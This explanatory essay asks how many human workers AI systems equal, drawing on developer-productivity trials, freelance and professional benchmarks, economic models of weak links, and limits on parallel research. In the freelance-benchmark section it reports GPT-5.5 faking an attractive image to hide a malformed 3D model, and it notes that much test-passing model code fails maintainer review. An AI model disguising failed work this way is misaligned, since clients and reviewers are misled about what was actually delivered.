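METR has measured the net effect of AI directly by comparing how long people take with and without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor.

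Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

A 19% slowdown adds about 23 minutes to a two-hour task. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. In the screen recordings, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Those shares are too small to explain the whole slowdown, especially since developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more often.

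These were difficult conditions for AI. The developers knew their projects well, which reduces h. The projects had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code, which reduces p. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large savings on new projects or unfamiliar code.

METR (2026) started a follow-up in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered more than 800 tasks by 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

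METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. One said they left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected a substantial benefit. The developer with the largest estimated benefit was 25% faster. The data don't include tasks that developers never submitted, so the reanalysis doesn't establish how much the heaviest users gained.

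People's own estimates are much higher. In METR's (2026) survey from May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025, although developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI around then. The survey and the trial covered different people, but the trial showed that developers can misjudge even whether AI saves them time. METR's staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

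Counting code avoids relying on self-reports, but it doesn't measure quality. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output if the code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. But developers in METR's first trial wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI, and still took longer to finish.

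### Code that passes tests but fails review

The success rate depends on who checks the work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a program grades AI solutions to them by running tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 of these solutions. The solutions came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and covered 95 problems in three projects. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each one.

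The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by this figure to allow for inconsistent reviewing. After that adjustment, approval rates were still 24 percentage points below the test results on average, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

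Suppose a system passes tests 60% of the time but maintainers approve only 36% of its work. On a four-hour task with a one-hour review, the estimated saving is 1.4 hours using the test pass rate but 0.44 hours using the maintainers' approval rate.

METR doesn't consider the gap a fundamental limit, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the latest in the study, may also do better. But small unfinished details don't seem to explain the gap, because scores were still about half the test results when METR counted every solution that maintainers rated more than 80% complete.

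In a study of contributions to OpenAI's Codex agent, Epoch AI estimated human hours only for merged changes. This excludes rejected work but doesn't subtract the time people spent on instructions and review, so the result is closer to p × h than to p × h − r.

### GDPval: savings with review included

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured success in a much wider range of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their jobs in 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts compared unlabeled work by people and by seven models (GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1). Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the human expert's.

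The researchers also used the retry calculation above to estimate costs for OpenAI's models. In this calculation, an expert reviews the output, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and does the task alone if the retries fail. They found that models could save both time and money this way.

Graders took more than an hour on average to compare at least two pieces of work and write detailed reasons for their rankings, so checking a single piece might take less time. If a review takes one hour, a seven-hour task with a 47.6% success rate saves 2.3 hours with one attempt, or 4.9 hours with unlimited independent attempts. Counting all attempted work would credit the model with the full seven hours.

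Newer models have replaced all seven, so the 47.6% success rate is out of date. The tasks also leave out part of the work, because the prompts provide the full context, which an employee would often have to find. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores on such tasks wouldn't show that AI could automate a whole profession.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

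*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete commissions, including architecture, animation and data analysis projects. Most came from freelancers on Upwork. The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent in the first round, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

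Scores have risen quickly since then. The table shows the first result and later scores from Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, as of July 2026. The last column is the success rate times 28.9 hours, the longest average review that would still break even.

| Agent | Successful projects | Break-even review time per project |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | 0.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 1.2 hours |
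| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 4.6 hours |

The 240 projects together represent about 6,900 hours of professional work. At Fable 5's success rate, a client would get acceptable work equivalent to about 1,100 of those hours. Subtracting two hours of review per project would leave about 600 hours.

The improvement came from more resources as well as better models. The first agents had a budget of up to $30 per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with more professional software and a second agent to criticize their work. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that US export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 projects. Fable 5 had scored 16.1% by then, and would have scored 14.6% if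 it had failed all the remaining projects.

The break-even times assume that agents succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones. The Center for AI Safety found this to be roughly true, although METR did not find it for software. Transcribing music can be quick for a professional but is beyond current models, while models can finish in minutes some coding jobs that would take a person hours. Failure still costs more on longer projects, because a client whose agent fails on a 100-hour project still has to pay for 100 hours of human work.

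### Will checking stay expensive?

Some people expect verification to become the scarce input as AI work gets cheaper. Even if a system always succeeds, someone who reviews every result spends r hours on each task. For four-hour tasks, one person can oversee 16 times as much work as they could do alone if each review takes 15 minutes, but only four times as much if it takes an hour, however many chips the company buys.

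Checking AI output carefully can take a lot of labor. For the freelance benchmark, Scale AI has three trained evaluators review each result and takes the majority vote, because judging a 3D model or an architectural plan requires opening the files and knowing what to look for. Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their week just to read what their agents write.

Others expect software to do most of the checking. Even an imperfect test helps if running it costs almost nothing. Suppose half of a system's attempts are good, and a test passes all of those and 40% of the bad ones. The company can run the system until an attempt passes, then send that attempt to a reviewer. About 71% of the attempts that reach the reviewer will be good, and the saving on a four-hour task with a one-hour review rises from 1 hour to 1.86 hours. This assumes that the system can eventually succeed at every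 task if it makes enough attempts.

In mathematics, a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, but doesn't have to check the argument line by line.

AI reviewers can help with less exact work. The Center for AI Safety found that results improved when a critic agent inspected each freelance project and sent it back for revision. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its own work, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred the model's work to the human version 5 percentage points more often.

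Finding some faults is easier than deciding whether a client should accept the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted its threshold until it matched human decisions on older models. On newer models, the judge greatly overestimated success:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models well, so it could track relative progress. But a count of human-equivalent workers depends on the absolute success rate, and using the judge's figure would almost triple the count for GPT-5.5. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was malformed. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI judges still have trouble operating 3D software.

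Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. It adds that more capable models have made such flaws easier to find. In METR's review of code, tests wrongly rejected valid solutions in only one of 27 problems. Bad code that passed the tests was a larger problem for the models in that study.

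So far, the evidence that checking can be quick is strongest where someone can specify a correct result exactly in advance. For other work, higher reliability may help more than better checking, because it lets people skip some reviews. If reviews catch every failure, skipping them saves time only when r is greater than (1 − p) × (L − h). For a four-hour task (h) with a 15-minute review (r) and a 90% success rate (p), a missed failure must lose less than 6.5 hours in total (L). At a 99% success rate, the limit rises to 29 hours.

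Epoch AI already partly automates one step of such a task, basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues dropped that step from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first attempt. A bad chart is easy to spot and quick to replace, but the faulty pilot experiment would have been harder to catch, and publishing its result could have wasted far more than 29 hours.

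## Can a system with uneven skills equal a full-time worker?

An AI system can save nearly all the time a person would spend on one task and none on the next, so it is hard to say what fraction of a full-time worker it equals.

In a hypothetical example, a job consists of five hours of coding, two of design and one of coordination with colleagues. An AI codes 20 times as fast as a person, designs at human speed and can't coordinate at all. For simplicity, we assume its work is as good as a person's and needs no checking.

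| What is counted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed, weighted by hours | (5 × 20 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 8 | 12.75 workers |
| Whole jobs the AI finishes alone | No coordination | 0 workers |
| Time to finish one job, with a person coordinating | 8 ÷ (0.25 + 2 + 1) | About 2.5 times as fast |
| Jobs one person can coordinate in a day | 8 ÷ 1 | 8 jobs instead of 1 |

The figure of 12.75 workers comes mostly from surplus code. The AI writes enough code in five hours for 20 of these jobs, but its two hours of design work are enough for only one.

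The last line applies if the company has eight such jobs and can run them side by side. Each job takes 2.25 hours of AI time, so eight jobs keep 2.25 copies of the AI busy for an eight-hour day. Without help, the person would have finished one job that day, so the copies add the work of seven people, or about three people per copy.

### Old weights and new weights

Statisticians call this an index-number problem. When several things change by different amounts, the average change depends on the weights, and more than one set of weights is reasonable. For example, a Laspeyres price index weights prices by what people bought before the change, and a Paasche index weights them by what people bought after it.

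Suppose the person does the coordination, so the three speeds are 20, 1 and 1. Before the AI arrived, the tasks took 5, 2 and 1 hours, and the average speed weighted by those hours is 12.9. Afterwards they take 0.25, 2 and 1 hours, and the average weighted by these new hours is 2.5, which equals the actual speed-up.

The gap widens as the AI gets better at what it already does well. If it coded 1,000 times as fast as a person, the average with the old weights would be above 600, but the job would still take three hours, a speed-up of 2.7. If it instead kept its old coding speed and learned to design twice as fast, that average would rise only from 12.9 to 13.1, but the job would take 2.25 hours, a speed-up of 3.6.

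The figures for the same AI change if the job has one hour of coding, five of design and two of coordination. The hours-weighted figure for the AI alone is then 3.1 workers, and the speed-up with a person coordinating is only 1.13.

### How far one task can make up for another

Adding up hours treats a surplus of code as if it could make up for missing coordination. Economists describe how far that is possible with the elasticity of substitution, σ, and usually combine tasks with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

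**output = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + w₃x₃^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

Each w is a task's share of the original hours, and each x is how much of that task gets done, relative to what a person does in a normal day. Here x is 20 for coding and 1 for design. For coordination it is 0 if the AI works alone and 1 if a person helps.

| σ | What it means | AI alone | With a person coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|
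| Infinite | Any task can fully replace any other | 12.75 | 12.9 |
| 2 | Tasks replace each other fairly easily | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Amounts multiply, so a zero anywhere gives zero | 0 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | Tasks replace each other poorly | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0 | The scarcest task sets the output | 0 | 1 |

The 2.5 at σ = 0.5 equals the speed-up, but the reasoning differs. In the formula, five hours of every day stay on coding, and the extra code makes up for a little of the scarce design. In the speed-up calculation, extra code can't replace any design, but whoever finishes the coding moves straight on to the next task. If nobody could move on, output would be 1, as in the last row.

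How easily labor moves therefore matters about as much as σ. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, people whose tasks disappear move freely to the tasks that remain. By the paper's own account, this assumption makes bottlenecks relatively weak and may overstate the pace of AI's effects. An alternative version of the model ties each worker to one task, which makes the bottlenecks as strong as possible.

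Economic models of AI often set σ below 1. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), for example, sets it between 0 and 1, so the work people still do continues to limit output even when machines become vastly more productive at the rest.

### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such limiting tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

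If coding takes five of a job's eight hours, infinitely fast coding would make the job 2.7 times as fast. By a similar calculation, if software is 2% of an economy, unlimited free software would make that economy only about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, add weak links to a model of economic growth and assume that the tasks people automate next are, on average, those with the highest labor costs. They attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy (2026). Their projections are modest by the standards of AI companies. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their projection that output will be 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

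In *weak links and limits to economic growth*, the blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) objects that even the fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, is too slow. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

Much of this dispute is about when the last tasks will be automated. While the AI in the example can't coordinate, one person can complete at most eight jobs a day. If the AI learned to coordinate at human speed, each job would still take 3.25 hours, but no person would be needed. The company could then run as many jobs as it had chips for. The AI's average speed would hardly change, but the number of people it could replace would rise from none to thousands.

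### When the quality of tasks multiplies

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, is an extreme version of the weak link. The whole process fails if any step fails, as David Autor explains in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. Improving one step also makes the others more valuable. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is "mostly on the beat".

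In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add that a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose the person in the example hands over only the coding and spends all eight hours on design and coordination, up from three. If both become 20% better and their qualities multiply, the result is worth 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as much. The job still takes a full day, so a measure of speed would show no gain.

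Estimates that score a job task by task and add up the scores can mislead, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating the next. Firms may therefore adopt several tools at once or none, even while the tools improve smoothly. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such scores overstate how many workers AI displaces, because they leave out the rising value of the work people still do.

Multiplication is a strong assumption, though. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) models a firm's output as the product of its workers' outputs. Under this formula, a tool that made each of ten workers 10% more productive would multiply the firm's output by 2.6. Few offices depend that heavily on every worker, since colleagues cover for one another and customers tolerate small faults.

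### Which jobs can be taken apart

The count of eight jobs a day holds only if the company can separate coordination from the rest of the work. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that how separable tasks are varies by occupation. In a weak bundle, AI can do one task while a person does the rest, so the person's job shrinks. In a strong bundle, AI improves the work, but the person has to stay involved in all of it. Because employers pay for whole jobs rather than separate tasks, a strong bundle protects workers even when AI could do many of its tasks.

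Seminar notes from Princeton list reasons the tasks in a job may be hard to separate: people need to synchronize their actions, knowledge from one task helps with another, or an employer can measure only the joint result. Radiologists read scans, but they also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. They remain among the best-paid specialists, despite Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 warning that AI would displace them.

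Suppose the coordinator in the example needs an extra hour to read the code and the design before answering colleagues' questions. The job then takes 4.25 hours, a speed-up of 1.9, and one person can handle four jobs a day instead of eight.

The order of the tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a sequence of steps, in which the gain from automating one step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it. If a person does the design and AI does the coding in ten pieces between design decisions, there are 20 handovers. At 15 minutes each, they take five hours, which is more than the 4.75 hours the AI saves on coding. If the AI does the design as well, most of the handovers disappear. The whole saving therefore depends on the AI's ability to do the design, even though it designs no faster than a person.

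### Work changes to suit the machine

All these calculations start from a list of tasks drawn up for human workers. A common objection is that firms will reorganize work around what machines do well, so today's mix of tasks is a poor guide to what AI can achieve.

In the example, the person could coordinate and do part of the design while the AI codes and designs the rest. If the tasks can overlap that freely, the job takes a little over an hour and a half, nearly five times as fast as before. Some of the coordination may also be needed only because several people share a project. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that AI can change the boundaries between jobs without automating anything, just by reducing the context people lose when they hand work over.

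Firms can also do more of the tasks that AI has made faster. The designer might replace an hour and a half of planning with trial versions that would have taken a person ten hours to code. The AI codes them in 30 minutes, so the job falls from 3.25 hours to 2.25. But the tasks would now take a person 16.5 hours, although a person working in the old way could have made the same product in eight. An estimator who adds up those hours would credit the AI with more than twice as much work as before, for the same product.

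In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes giving up on making Claude work like a graduate student and looking instead for problems that suit it. The result was BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were technically correct but of little scientific interest until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. Once the problems suited Claude, the next bottleneck was judging which ones were important.

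Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* starts from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people will do the last 10% of a job once AI does the other 90%. Workers may then spend the whole day on that last part, or the same amount of work may need fewer people. The outcome depends partly on how much more customers buy when the service gets cheaper or better, which a list of tasks can't show.

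### Where the bottlenecks have moved in science

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, looked for such shifts among researchers. They combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI and said they put most of that time back into research. The average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

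For each of these scientists, seven hours is a little over a sixth of a full-time worker's 40-hour week. Yet Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as experiments and data collection, in the past two years. Some 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. A backlog can grow even if laboratories haven't slowed down, because ideas are arriving faster than anyone can test them.

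Checking AI output uses up some of the time that AI saves. Among people who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it verifying what the AI produced, which is more than an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours. Checking takes longer in some fields. A biologist, for example, may have to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system.

The survey has weaknesses as a measure of output. Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) that the study didn't examine the quality of the waiting hypotheses. About half the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so some of the extra ideas may be worth less than the old ones.

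Usage records show the same unevenness without relying on scientists' own estimates of time saved. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) classified 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), writing takes 16% of research time but made up 32% of sessions with Claude's general interface, while data gathering takes 29% of the time but made up under 12% of those sessions. *Science at the Frontier* (2026), by Liao, Shan and Chatterji at OpenAI, found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT, and that scientists followed up on the output after about a third of requests.

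Anthropic's researchers also modeled how much more research AI could produce. In statistics and computer science, AI's current abilities would roughly double output, and automating every non-physical step would multiply it by up to 15 or 16. They present these as scenarios, not forecasts. In the simple speed-up calculation, a 16-fold gain requires everything AI can't do to fit into 6% of the original time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that biology and chemistry would gain less because laboratory work limits them.

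### A task list for AI research

There is no agreed list of AI research tasks for calculating such shares. Economists usually use O\*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 occupations, but its entries are broad. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do.

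Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list, with over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category covers operations, such as watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping models available to customers. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might automate its parts at very different times. It also separated decisions that need "taste", such as whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will make them well.

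Epoch AI rated each task by how much current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly directs the work. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, under supervision, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and suggests that a better version could produce a trend to extrapolate, such as the share of tasks that AI has automated.

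Such a trend would bring back the index-number problem. The AI in the example would score 5 for coding, 5 for design and 0 for coordination. Its average, weighted by hours, would be 4.4, even though it can't finish the job. The scale also gives coding and design the same rating, although the AI is 20 times as fast as a person at one and no faster at the other. The separate ratings are more useful than their average because they show which tasks still need a person.

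Epoch AI raises the further difficulty that some human tasks, such as writing memos to summarize results, may become unnecessary if AI systems share information in other ways. Future systems might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and a list of tasks based on today's workflows would then miss important work.

### Safety thresholds based on workers

AI companies have also used comparisons with workers to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. They often revise their safeguard policies, and the wordings below are from 2025.

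OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement at a model whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar total cost.

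The AI in the example would fail Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's tests because it can't do the whole job. It might pass OpenAI's, because it makes the job about 2.5 times as fast, while an assistant as capable as the researcher could at best double the researcher's output. Two companies could therefore test the same model accurately and reach opposite conclusions.

None of the three companies could measure its threshold directly. OpenAI used research and engineering tests as stand-ins, and an internal advisory group reviewed the results and made recommendations to the company's leaders. Google DeepMind ran tests with alert levels meant to trigger before a model reached the threshold. Anthropic combined tests with its staff's judgment. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, none of the 18 employees it surveyed thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

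A survey is a reasonable way to find missing skills, since people who use a model every day know what it can't do. It is less reliable for measuring how much the model speeds up their work, which the developers in METR's first trial misjudged.

Replacement is also the wrong test if the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, because a model can more than double a team's pace while the team still needs every member. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers of misuse sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link. A model with superhuman programming skills could help attack a financial system even if it couldn't do all the work of any job.

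The worker used for comparison also changes. Once AI writes most of the code, a company will hire junior researchers for other work, and a model that could have done the junior job of 2024 may be unable to do the new one. OpenAI's 2024 baseline avoids this problem, but each year fewer of its researchers will remember working without AI.

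## Do a thousand copies add up to a thousand workers?

Multiplying one copy's output by the number of copies gives the right total only if the copies don't have to wait for one another, communicate or take care not to duplicate work. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made this argument about people in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. He argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task without communicating. Managers who planned software in person-months assumed this was always so, as if ten people could do in one month what one person does in ten. The assumption is roughly true of picking cotton, but not of writing a large program, because each programmer's changes can break someone else's work.

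A group of n workers has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who may need to talk, so 10 workers make 45 pairs and 1,000 make 499,500. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, apply this formula to AI agents and note that it counts possible rather than actual conversations. If 999 workers talk only to a coordinator, there are 999 links, but the coordinator has to handle all of them.

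Work that has to happen in order sets another limit, even if nobody needs to talk. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed this out for parallel processors in 1967, and the rule is now known as Amdahl's law:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)**

Here s is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence. If s is 5%, 1,000 workers finish 19.6 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish 20 times as fast. The first 100 workers give a speed-up of 16.8, so the other 900 add less than 3. For 1,000 workers to give a 500-fold speed-up, s would have to be only 0.1%.

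Large teams look worse once the time for Brooks's conversations is included. Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 hours, and each pair of workers has to spend one hour talking to each other. If 5% of the work has to be done sequentially, the speed-up peaks at about 9 times, with 31 workers. A team of 1,000 would take longer than one person working alone.

All of this applies to a single project. A company with 1,000 unrelated projects can give one to each copy and get 1,000 times the output of one copy. The same copies can therefore count as 1,000 workers or as fewer than 20, depending on what they work on. Research falls in between, because scientists can pursue many ideas at once but also build on each other's results.

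### How much research do researchers duplicate?

Economists who study growth often count N researchers as N^λ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 economic model of AI research, calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". When λ is below 1, people working in parallel partly repeat each other's work, so doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

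Published models use very different values for the exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 0.75, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so 1,000 researchers count as 178. *GATE* uses 0.4 for software research in one calculation and 0.14 in another, which would make 1,000 researchers count as 16 or 2.6.

None of these values was measured directly. Researchers can observe how fast a technology has improved and how fast the effort behind it has grown, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how to infer the returns to research from those two rates. When growth is steady, dividing the first rate by the second gives λ ÷ φ, where φ describes how quickly further progress gets harder. *GATE* uses a ratio of 1.25 for software, which fits λ = 0.4 with φ = 0.32 and λ = 1 with φ = 0.8 equally well. But 1,000 researchers count as 16 if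 λ is 0.4 and as 1,000 if λ is 1.

Even the ratio is uncertain. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimated it at 0.825 for computer chess, the field with the best data. Its 90% intervals were about 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision and 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming, a type of optimization.

λ may also change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might take on the most divisible work first, leaving work that is harder to share. Its historical data show research effort growing by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, or about 36-fold over 85 years, so they are a weak guide to what would happen if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold within a few years.

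### One fast copy or thirty slow ones

Multiplying copies by serial speed counts one copy at 30 times human speed and 30 copies at human speed as 30 workers each. But on a project where 5% of the work must be done in sequence, the 30 copies finish only 12 times as fast as one person, while the fast copy finishes 30 times as fast. With λ at 0.75, the 30 copies count as 13 researchers because they duplicate some of each other's work, a loss the fast copy avoids by working alone.

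Speed helps most when each step depends on the one before, while extra copies are more useful when the work involves waiting for physical processes. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had its own robot, so a group could test many hypotheses at once. Adding agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time needed to find a good way to train the robots. A single agent thinking 30 times as fast would have spent most of its time waiting for its robot to move.

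Current agents may also be poor at using extra steps. A copy running at double speed for six hours completes as many steps as an ordinary copy does in twelve. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that extending a session from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score on a machine learning task only from 52.0 to 52.7 out of 100. Two cooperating agents working for six hours, at the same cost as one working for twelve, raised it by 5.4 points.

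The problem seems to arise partly because agents get stuck on their own earlier attempts. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let a stalled agent make 30 more proposals in a programming contest, and its best score rose by 1.6%. When they discarded its history and gave a fresh agent only the best solution so far, the score rose by 4.5% at about half the cost. A very fast copy would probably need such restarts to make good use of its speed.

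### Trammell's limit on parallel research

If λ is constant and above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argues that this is implausible.

The argument starts from a difference between making goods and finding ideas. A company that doubles everything in a robot factory can at least make twice as many robots, but doubling a research team may not double its useful discoveries, because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

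Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it with today's tools, since they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once. Trammell calls such tools and methods "parallelization technology", and makes effective research input depend on whichever is scarcer:

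**effective research input = the smaller of (research effort available) and (research effort that current methods can absorb)**

Suppose current methods can use the work of at most 10,000 researchers. Going from 10,000 to 1 million would then add nothing until the methods improved. Without that limit, and with λ at 0.75, the same increase would make progress 32 times as fast.

The limit matters most after AI takes over AI research. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Economists usually judge whether this loop would accelerate by asking whether algorithms have historically improved faster than research inputs have grown. If they have improved more slowly, the loop doesn't explode in Trammell's model either. If they have improved faster, there are three possibilities:

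| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens after automation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The usual result holds, and progress explodes |
| Faster than the technological frontier, but slower than research inputs | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

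Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organize them. If so, we can learn little about the limit from historical data.

In AI research, the limit has two main causes. Training runs contain long series of computations that must be done in order, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. Researchers also have to plan different experiments, learn from one another and combine the results.

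AI systems may handle this second problem much better than people. A new copy can start with the same weights and context as an experienced one, without years of education, and copies can exchange code, experiment logs and machine-readable results. Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI could raise the limit a great deal, but only once. Today's copies are much more alike than people are, though developers might eventually train them to think more differently from one another than people do.

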